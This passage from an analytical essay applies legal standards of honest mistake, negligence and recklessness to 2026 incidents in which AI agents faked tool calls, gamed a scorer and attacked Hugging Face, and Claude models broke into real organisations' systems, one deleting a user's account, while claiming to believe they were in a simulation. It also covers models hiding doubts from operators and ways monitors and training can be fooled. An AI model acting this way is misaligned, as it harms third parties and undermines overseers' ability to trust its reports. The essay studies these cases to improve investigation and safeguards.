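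If Mythos 5 had been willing to attack only because it believed in the simulation, removing the grounds for that belief should have stopped it. Another possible explanation is that the copy doing the task went on believing in the simulation while the copy answering questions did not. The model's reasoning gives this explanation only limited support. Mythos 5 often did argue that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues considered clearly invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. But depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about real-world harm. In the others, the model may not have considered whether anyone was real, just as Mrs Proudman may not have considered whether Hawke had a licence.

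The researchers finally added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 cases. These cases are not quite the same as disobeying a clear order, because such an instruction would normally come from the user or operator, and the model noticed that its summary now contradicted itself. But believing it was in a simulation could not have excused the attacks, because the instruction prohibited them whether or not the maintainer was real.

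## How sure to be, and what follows from each verdict

The engineers who lost the orders will rarely be certain about any of this. Fresh copies of the agent may give conflicting answers, a probe may raise a false alarm, and the log may fit two or three explanations. The engineers still have to decide whether to put the agent back into use. Courts manage this kind of doubt by deciding in advance who must prove what, and to what standard.

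### Who has to prove a mistake

In most common-law countries the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and this usually includes disproving a mistake. The House of Lords laid down the general rule in *Woolmington v DPP* (1935). Reginald Woolmington had shot his wife, and he said the gun went off by accident while he was threatening to kill himself. The trial judge told the jury that Woolmington had to prove it was an accident. The Lords quashed the conviction, because a reasonable doubt about whether he meant to fire was enough to acquit him. In the same way, the prosecution had to prove that Gladstone Williams did not believe the youth was being attacked.

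The accused normally has to raise the issue first, which lawyers call an evidential burden. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, he must point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility that he made the mistake. This requirement is low, but some people fail to meet it. In *CTM v The Queen*, the High Court of Australia accepted that a teenager charged with having sex with a girl under 16 could rely on an honest and reasonable belief that she was older. It still dismissed his appeal, because there was too little evidence that he had held that belief.

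Canada puts more of the burden on the accused for strict liability offences. In *R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), a pollution case, its Supreme Court held that the accused must prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that he made a reasonable mistake. One reason was that the accused is usually the only one who knows what precautions he took.

### Which default suits an agent

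The criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects people from being imprisoned for things they did not do. Losing permission to delete database tables does no comparable harm to an AI agent, so there is less reason to require that much proof before restricting the agent.

The Canadian reason also applies differently to an AI agent. A motorist may be the only witness to what he checked, whereas an agent leaves a log. The company that keeps the log has the private knowledge, so it makes sense to expect it to produce the log.

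However, logs can be incomplete or false. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that most of the transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done. At least 96 contained tool calls that the agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

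Training can also teach a system to present its wrong actions as honest mistakes. Suppose a developer deducts ten points for a wrong deletion, but only two if the agent's reasoning contains a plausible innocent belief. A wrong deletion then scores better if it follows a sentence such as "this looks like test data". The sentence takes almost no effort to write, so training will favour it whether or not the model believes it. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it would affect every copy of the model. The same thing could happen if reviewers drop the dishonest-looking sessions from the training data and keep the rest.

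A sensible default would therefore treat honesty and care separately. Honest mistake should be considered only if the agent's own statement of belief is backed by some sign of that belief that it had no reason to produce for a reader, such as having left the table out of a sales total an hour earlier. Anyone who alleges deception should then have to prove it, because that verdict leads to the harshest responses. On care, the agent's defenders should have to show what it checked.

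### How much one test can prove

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 wrong actions by its agents, and 20 of them were deceptive. Its test for deception catches 80% of the deceptive cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

20 × 0.80 = 16 deceptive cases flagged

980 × 0.05 = 49 other cases flagged

Only 16 of the 65 flagged cases, about a quarter, are deceptive. The test is fairly good, but there are so many more innocent cases that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct flags. A clean result is much more informative, since only four of the 935 unflagged cases are deceptive, though this is partly because deception was rare to begin with.

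Odds make it easier to add further evidence. Before the test, the odds of deception are 20 to 980. A flag multiplies them by the rate at which the test flags deceptive cases divided by the rate at which it flags others:

(20/980) × (0.80/0.05) = 16/49

Each independent flag from a test this good multiplies the odds of deception by 16. If the company applies a second such test to the 65 flagged cases, it should flag about 12.8 of the 16 deceptive cases and 2.45 of the other 49. About 84% of the cases flagged twice are then deceptive. But requiring both flags misses more than seven of the 20 deceptive cases, instead of four.

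The second test has to be independent, meaning that it doesn't tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the first. Two probes trained on similar examples might both raise a false alarm when an agent reads a fraud report. Suppose the second probe flags 95% of the real cases that the first one caught, but also 60% of its false alarms. Then only about 15 of the 45 cases flagged twice, or a third, are deceptive. The engineers would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as asking a fresh copy a neutral question and doing a rerun in which the agent has no reader to impress. Even these may fail on the same cases if the model recognises both as tests.

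The starting odds matter as much as the test. If the company tests only agents that altered their own logs, and half of those are deceptive, one flag raises the probability of deception to 94%. Nobody knows the starting odds for agents in general. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but calculating a base rate would also require a count of honest errors over the same period.

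### The cost of each wrong verdict

How sure the engineers should be depends on what they lose by being wrong. Let *D* be the cost of excusing a deceiver, *E* the cost of condemning an honest error, and *p* the probability of deception. Condemning the agent is the better choice if:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *E*

which is the same as *p* > *E*/(*D* + *E*). The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read this as making *E* ten times *D*, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The balance of probabilities used in civil cases treats the two errors as equally bad, which gives 50%.

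For agents, excusing a deceiver may well be the worse error, because the same model may be running in thousands of other sessions. The table compares four policies for the 1,000 cases, measuring cost in units of one wrongly condemned error:

| Policy | Others condemned | Deceivers excused | Cost if *D* = 10 | Cost if *D* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse everyone | 0 | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| Condemn after one flag | 49 | 4 | 89 | 129 |
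| Condemn after two independent flags | 2.45 | 7.2 | 74 | 146 |
| Condemn everyone | 980 | 0 | 980 | 980 |

Requiring two flags is the better policy unless excusing a deceiver is more than about 14.5 times as bad as condemning an honest error. Above that threshold, requiring only one flag is better, even though three-quarters of the agents condemned under that policy did not deceive anyone.

In these figures, condemnation is a single action, but *E* depends on what the engineers do. Suspending an agent's delete permission for a week does little harm if the agent turns out to be honest, while withdrawing a model that a hospital relies on could do a great deal. So the engineers can set different thresholds for different measures. After a single flag, they can preserve the logs and suspend the risky permission, and keep permanent measures for stronger evidence.

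Both errors also affect later behaviour if the verdicts feed into training. Excusing agents too easily rewards them for claiming that a wrong action was an honest mistake. Treating every admitted error as dishonest rewards them for admitting nothing, which would undo the benefit of training them to confess.

### A response for each verdict

The response should address the cause, and the engineers should then test whether it worked. For the deleted orders, that might look like this:

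| Verdict | Response | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated error | Rename the table, tell agents about the switch and keep a backup | Fewer errors, and confidence still matches accuracy |
| Negligence | Train the agent to check before deleting, and have the database refuse a deletion until the check has run | Fresh copies make suitable checks on unfamiliar tables without a reminder |
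| Biased reasoning or deliberate avoidance | Run the check automatically, let a separate system judge the result, and train on tasks that reward stopping | The agent stops when the evidence goes against finishing the job |
| Recklessness or deception | Withdraw the permission, preserve the logs and investigate other sessions | The agent stops when it knows of the danger and thinks nobody is watching |

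Calibrated errors call for the most restraint. If a developer penalises a well-calibrated agent for errors that occur at the rate its confidence implies, the agent may learn to refuse useful work or understate its confidence, and the table name would still be as misleading as before.

Recklessness and deception both justify restricting the agent, but they call for different investigations. If the agent wrote that the orders might be live but went ahead anyway, the engineers can still use its other reports, and they need to find out why it accepted the risk. If it lied about the orders, every earlier report they accepted on its word is in doubt, and they should recheck its past work.

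When the engineers can't agree on a verdict, they can start with measures that would help under several verdicts. A database that refuses to delete recently changed tables stops an agent that is honestly mistaken, careless or biased, and many dishonest ones too. The check has to run outside the agent's control, because an agent that can fake tool calls could also fake the result of a check it ran itself.

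### When the agent has an excuse and its owner does not

An agent's honest mistake does not clear the company that runs it, as Air Canada discovered in a dispute over a few hundred dollars.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the time limit and did not get the reduced fare.

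In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

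Rivers did not ask what the chatbot believed, and evidence that it had made a sincere error would not have helped Air Canada. The decision gives a careful operator less guidance, because Air Canada offered no information about how its chatbot worked and Rivers did not say what care would have been enough. The result might be different if a company had tested its chatbot against its own policies every night and the chatbot still gave one wrong answer.

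California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316*, which the governor approved in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

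Because of that exception, the agent's mistake could still matter. If customers whose orders vanished sued the company there, it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, but not that the agent had acted on its own. Its argument would be stronger if every careful system had made the same error. But this company chose the misleading table name itself and told nobody about it.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is another source of rules for those who deploy AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this law to AI agents and warns that monitoring may fail when they work very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. That seems a good reason to judge operators largely on what they did before the agent started. For example, a company that cannot watch every deletion can still decide beforehand which tables the agent can delete.

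### Investigations by outsiders

The company that runs an agent usually holds the evidence and may share the blame, so not everyone will be convinced when it calls a wrong action an honest mistake. On 28 July 2026, METR's *Updates* announced a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate misaligned behaviour, meaning sophisticated actions that violate what people intended. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with outsiders leading the work or at least reviewing it.

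The investigators would first ask how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, whether copies of it colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

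METR soon had a chance to try some of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to analyse the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a place where they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

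The agents did make a mistake of fact. They concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. The mistake doesn't excuse them, because cheating would have been even more clearly forbidden if they had been right.

The agents were not mistaken about their permission to attack Hugging Face either. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, though it checked this in a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. In a wider scan, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they meant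 to deceive people. The evidence therefore supports a knowing breach of limits much more than an honest mistake, but it is less clear on whether the agents meant to deceive humans.

The inquiry fell well short of the July proposal:

| What METR wanted in July | What it had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
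| Complete transcripts | A little over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The questions did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's remedies would succeed. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's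 conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

It needed that access because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis by the same model suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission. These two readings are a poor substitute for two independent tests, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

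Restricting a model can obstruct investigation, as it did with the missing model. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that METR could not rerun the agents from the point before the attack with different information. A developer could instead keep such a model out of ordinary use and let investigators rerun it under supervision.

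In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted the auditors' access to any information. Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not released its logs, and wrote that its answers showed it had made significant security errors, including poor isolation of the agents. Those errors could make OpenAI more responsible for the attack without making the agents' conduct any more of a mistake.

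*Moffatt* suggests one way to treat missing records. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. The Civil Resolution Tribunal explained that an adjudicator may assume that evidence withheld "without sufficient explanation" would not have helped the party that withheld it. A developer that claims an agent made an honest mistake but won't release the session log should face the same assumption.

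Applying this too readily could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. OpenAI did not have to invite METR, and METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other companies. A company may also have good reasons for keeping security details or training methods from the public. But those reasons rarely justify withholding the records from an investigator who has agreed to confidentiality, and a developer that refuses even confidential access should not get the benefit of the doubt.

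## The 2026 Claude incidents judged question by question

By late July 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each model therefore started with a false belief that came from its own developer, which gives it a stronger claim to an honest mistake than most AI agents will have.

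The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built them. The prompts set no limits on where a model could look, and the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products. There were seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours:

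| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, then used login details leaked by one of the 15 outside systems that installed it | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| An unreleased research model | Lost its target, looked for another and broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
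| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and copied user data | In the worst run, it deleted a user's account and carried on until the system stopped responding |
| An early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, meaning a version saved partway through training | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's details | It used up its allowance of text |

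Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its first search covered 141,006 runs and found three of the incidents. The search missed the one from January involving Opus 4.6, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

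On 30 July, Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the set-up had led its models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulations. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the claim about the models' belief as fact, reporting that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation".

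The main evidence for that belief was the model's own reasoning, in which it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic suspected the model of motivated reasoning and recklessness, though it still thought the set-up had contributed. Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now thought that its models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, and that it should not have relied "solely on what Claude said it believed".

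Anthropic had the same logs in September as in July, but had done more with them. It had paused the recorded sessions at many points to ask the models questions, and had examined the state of the networks. It had also resampled the sessions by rerunning the models from chosen points, often with the evidence edited.

Some coverage of the September report still emphasized the configuration error. The cause "was not a model deciding to break out", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That fairly describes how the models got online, but it doesn't explain why they attacked what they found there.

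### What each model believed

Mythos 5 wrote throughout its run that it was on a simulated internet, and some of its conduct fits that belief. For example, it entered a standard test card number on a real payment page, though a real payment system would reject it. But a belief also has to guide what an agent does, and the evidence on that point is much less favourable to Mythos 5.

Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to publishing the package, editing the results it had received to make its surroundings look more real or more fake. When the evidence pointed to a real system, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the rate at which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and went on "regardless".

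A plain statement had much more effect. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never carried out its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. So its view of its surroundings did matter, but it would stop only if it was nearly certain they were real. Like a hunter who shoots at a moving bush unless somebody shouts that a person is behind it, Mythos 5 seems not to have really been relying on a belief that its target was safe to act on.

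Opus 4.7 held a different belief. It recognised that the company was real, and said so in 89% of its answers when Anthropic paused the session and asked. It also said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to enter the system. When Anthropic asked more openly what the system was, the model gave these average probabilities:

- 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers
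- 27% that somebody had built it for the exercise
- 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise

Resampling shows that the belief about permission was the one that guided Opus 4.7:

| Change to the session | Acted against the real company | Of which, more than reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
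| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

"More than reading" covers changing data, scanning the system and trying to get past its login. Most of the behavior counted in the 69% was less aggressive than readers might assume from that figure. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already believed it was. Signs that the model lacked permission greatly reduced its attacks. That is how an agent should behave if it sincerely believes it has permission.

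The unreleased research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet and that the machines near its lost target were targets for other contestants. This belief guided its actions. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company. When Anthropic replaced the company's name and other details with obviously fictional ones, the model never stood down. When Anthropic instead inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning asserting that the situation was real, it always stood down. With a neutral sentence, it stood down in 14% of replays. Writing a conclusion into a model's reasoning influences it much more strongly than showing it evidence, so we can't infer from the 100% figure how it would respond to ordinary signs of a real system.

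With nothing changed, the research model stood down within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. In July, Anthropic had cited its decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models, but this rate suggests that the company was partly lucky. The model might still have stopped later. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would probably have stopped within 13 stretches:

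1 − (1 − 0.055)¹³ ≈ 0.52

If whatever led Claude to continue once would do so again, the chances were not independent, and it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know whether this or independence is closer to the truth.

The Opus 4.6 checkpoint never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. When asked about them, it said somebody had built them for the exercise (79% of answers) or that the organisers had arranged for a real third party to take part (21%). Anthropic has not resampled this session, so it is unclear how much this belief guided the attack.

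### Whether they meant what they wrote

Tests of honesty compare a model's answers with and without pressure, and Anthropic made a roughly similar comparison here. During the session, it asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. This suggests that it sometimes kept its doubts from the people running the exercise. However, it did not acknowledge the possibility in nearly three-quarters of its private answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it knew all along that the session was not a simulation and described it as one only for its readers.

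Mythos 5 also changed its answers when Anthropic challenged them. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it dismissed the 5% as a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%. Across all the cases in which it had admitted some possibility of harm, it switched to claiming certainty 56% of the time when challenged like this, and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Because the challenge contained no new evidence about the target, at least some of these answers cannot have been honest reports of a settled belief.

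Mythos 5's doubts had mostly faded by the time it published the package, much as those of Clifford's shipowner had before his ship sailed. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in almost 90% of its answers. The rate had fallen to around 15% by about action 250 and was close to zero at publication, at about action 1,400. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly chose actions that might do harm. The later answers are consistent with the model having talked itself out of the worry. But the rate also changed sharply both times software condensed the session into a summary, falling to near zero after the first summary and jumping to about 40% after the second. The way a summary describes the situation may therefore affect the model's view as much as the evidence does.

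Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down, using a tool that describes the network's internal state in ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model referred to its surroundings as simulated, the descriptions contained some indication that the surroundings were real. The tool can invent things, though, and Anthropic treats its results as weak evidence.

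None of this proves that Mythos 5 lied. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly, and none of the models in the four incidents tried to hide what it had done. The best reading is that Mythos 5 was less sure than it claimed at the start and later came to believe its own account. Its reasoning could also have misled an automated reader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when shown the reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was hidden.

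Opus 4.7 seems to have sincerely believed it had permission, but it had never examined that belief. After it said that it was authorised, Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The second question was leading, because it also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. The concession is therefore poor evidence that Opus 4.7 had known all along that it lacked permission. It is better evidence of the vague assumption that Gleeson CJ described in car owners, which lasts only until somebody asks about it.

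When Anthropic suggested to the research model that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of reality, the model admitted at least some bias every time and admitted it fully in 60% of answers. In 28%, it decided that its surroundings were real after all. This question was also leading, but Mythos 5 admitted bias much less readily in its own session.

### How they handled the evidence

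To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, Anthropic showed each result from the session separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not say whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

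The gap overstates the bias. Anthropic's prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation, which should make anyone slower to treat a realistic web page as real. The copies saw each result without that prompt. They were also answering a direct question, whereas the 1% includes only what the model remarked on unprompted. A fairer comparison would give the copies the original prompt and the results, but leave out the model's plan and earlier arguments.

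Still, the difference is very large, and Mythos 5's arguments were bad. Early on, it recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. People always use a model after its training data ends, so real systems should also show a later date than the model expects. When security scanners began installing its package, it decided that they were scripted characters, and an agent that can explain away any evidence like this can't tell when its theory is wrong.

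The research model tried much harder to find out where it was. Its target had disappeared because the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model then used about 50,000 tokens testing its surroundings and weighing the results. A security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but a well-known public collection of files was missing, and some replies seemed to come back too fast for a real connection. Fresh copies of the model classified 66% of this evidence as pointing to the real internet. The original model had classified 31% that way, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous.

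This gap is narrower than the one for Mythos 5, partly because it covers only the period when the research model was actively considering the question. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays, so the error was not a fluke. When Anthropic supplied only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model correctly concluded that it was and attacked none of the real targets, but it always began looking for a simulated target instead. It accepted that a system was real much more readily than it accepted that it had nothing left to attack.

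Neither model fits the legal definition of wilful blindness well. Mythos 5 usually thought it unlikely that the internet was real, whereas the definition requires believing it highly probable. But it didn't test its surroundings systematically, and in five places it responded to a sign that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. Those remarks concerned practical questions and never a harmful step, so they suggest a lack of interest in the answer more than an effort to avoid it.

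Opus 4.7 hardly looked for evidence about whether it had permission to attack, so it had little evidence to misread. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model's reasoning considered who owned the system or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of cases. In the worst run, it had failed to find the hidden information after some 1,800 actions against the proper target. It then found the real company and treated the shared name and its own ability to reach the site as reason enough to attack.

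Momentum may explain part of this. Anthropic inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read before the harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% when the model took one turn of its own after the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. Anthropic saw the same pattern with the research model and Opus 4.7. The agents could still read the reminder, but it seems to have influenced them less as they got back into their work.

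### Whether a careful system would have believed it

The case for the models is strongest at the start of each run. A model has good reason to trust its developer's description of an exercise. Exercises often contain realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real. Models also do much of their training in simulated environments, where they are usually right to guess that something is simulated. All four models could reasonably have started by assuming that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

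For Mythos 5, that assumption had stopped being reasonable long before the package went online. To open an account on the registry, the model needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so it looked for money to buy one. Even in its forgiving July write-up, Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

The low probabilities that Mythos 5 gave when challenged would not have justified going ahead either. Suppose the chance that the registry was real was only 2%. Developers run exercises like this thousands of times, and a model that accepted that risk each time would attack strangers about 20 times in every 1,000 runs. In Hand's terms, the burden of avoiding the risk was leaving one exercise unfinished.

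Anthropic also put other models in the same positions, much as Evans and colleagues propose for judging negligence, and recorded how often they held back on the next turn. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back about 23% of the time. Opus 4.8, an earlier model, did so about 80% of the time, and most of the others did so more than half the time, so better behaviour was clearly feasible.

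The same comparison gives less clear results for the other two. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time in the research model's position. The research model almost never did, but neither did Opus 4.7 or the newer Opus 5. Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time in its own position, and most other models did so only 20% to 41% of the time there. Its mistake was therefore common, though as the tugs without radios showed, a precaution can be reasonable even if few take it. In all these tests, a model was continuing a session that another model had begun, and it may abandon a plan more readily when the plan is not its own.

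The people who set up the exercises share some responsibility for the models' errors. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could not finish and tried to abort, but the command failed because of another configuration error by Anthropic. The model tried to give up seven more times. Its failed attempts to stop give it a better excuse for continuing to work, but not for breaking into a machine that it had no clear reason to think was part of its task. It could have reported the problem and done nothing until its allowance ran out.

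A working way to quit the task would probably have prevented the research model's attack as well. Anthropic replayed that session with an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay began at the point where the model discovered its target was gone, the model always gave up within four turns. When the replay began later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

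Anthropic now tells its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The phrasing matters for judging mistakes because a model that was told there is no internet can explain away any sign of one. If it was told not to use the internet, it has to stop when it finds a connection, whether or not it thinks the connection is real.

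### If the beliefs had been true

Mythos 5 does better on this question than on some of the others. In a simulation, its package would have reached only simulated systems. Anthropic thinks it plausible, but is not sure, that publishing the package was the intended solution. The model also understood that the same act would be wrong on the real internet, so its mistake was about the facts rather than the rules.

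One difficulty is that the package went on a public registry, so even within the fiction it would have affected people who had nothing to do with the target. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". A model following that advice would not have published the package. The other difficulty is that Mythos 5 does not seem to have acted because of its belief, since it went ahead about as often when it had written that the target might be real.

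The research model's belief, even if true, would have done less to justify its action. If the neighbouring machines had been other contestants' targets, they still would not have been its own, and breaking into them could have spoiled someone else's exercise. The prompt did not forbid this, but the model said in one of its answers to Anthropic that it would not attack other participants' systems whatever its goal.

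For Opus 4.7, the answer depends on the action. If the company had agreed to take part, the model could properly have tested the company's login and searched for the hidden name. Such an agreement would be much less likely to cover deleting a real user's account or reading users' private conversations.

If somebody had built the machines for the exercise, as the checkpoint believed, its attack would probably have been acceptable, and the personal details it read would have been invented. If the machines had belonged to a real organisation that had agreed to take part, as the checkpoint sometimes wrote, the same doubt would arise as for Opus 4.7.

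### A verdict on each model

These verdicts use the standards set out earlier:

| Question | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did it believe? | That the internet was simulated, though only near-certainty of the opposite would stop it | That it was in a sealed copy of the internet | That the company was real and the attack authorised | That the machines were part of the exercise |
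| Was the belief sincere? | Doubtful early on, probably sincere later | Probably | Probably, but unexamined | Probably, on thin evidence |
| Did it avoid or explain away evidence? | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, but it also ran real tests | It hardly looked for any | Unclear, as it rarely raised the question |
| Was the belief reasonable? | At first, but not when it published | At first, but not after its tests | No | Doubtful once it left its intended target |
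| Would the act have been right? | Arguably, if no real person could be harmed | Doubtful | Some of the reading, but not the deletion | Probably |
| Verdict | Recklessness, helped by biased reasoning | Biased reasoning, despite some care | Negligence, close to recklessness | Negligence, provisionally |
| Strongest contrary reading | It trusted its developer and dropped the plan when told plainly that the host was real | The evidence was mixed, and it stopped without prompting | The matching name made the company look like part of the exercise | It tried eight times to stop, and Anthropic's software prevented it |

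The verdict on Opus 4.7 is the closest, and the choice is between recklessness and negligence. Anthropic calls its conduct reckless because it attacked a system it knew was real. But under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness about permission requires awareness of a serious risk that permission was lacking. When asked, the model gave a 25% chance that the system belonged to an unrelated company, and awareness of that risk during the attack would be more than enough for recklessness. Its reasoning hardly ever raised the risk unprompted, though, so it may not have been thinking about it at the time, which would make its conduct negligent.

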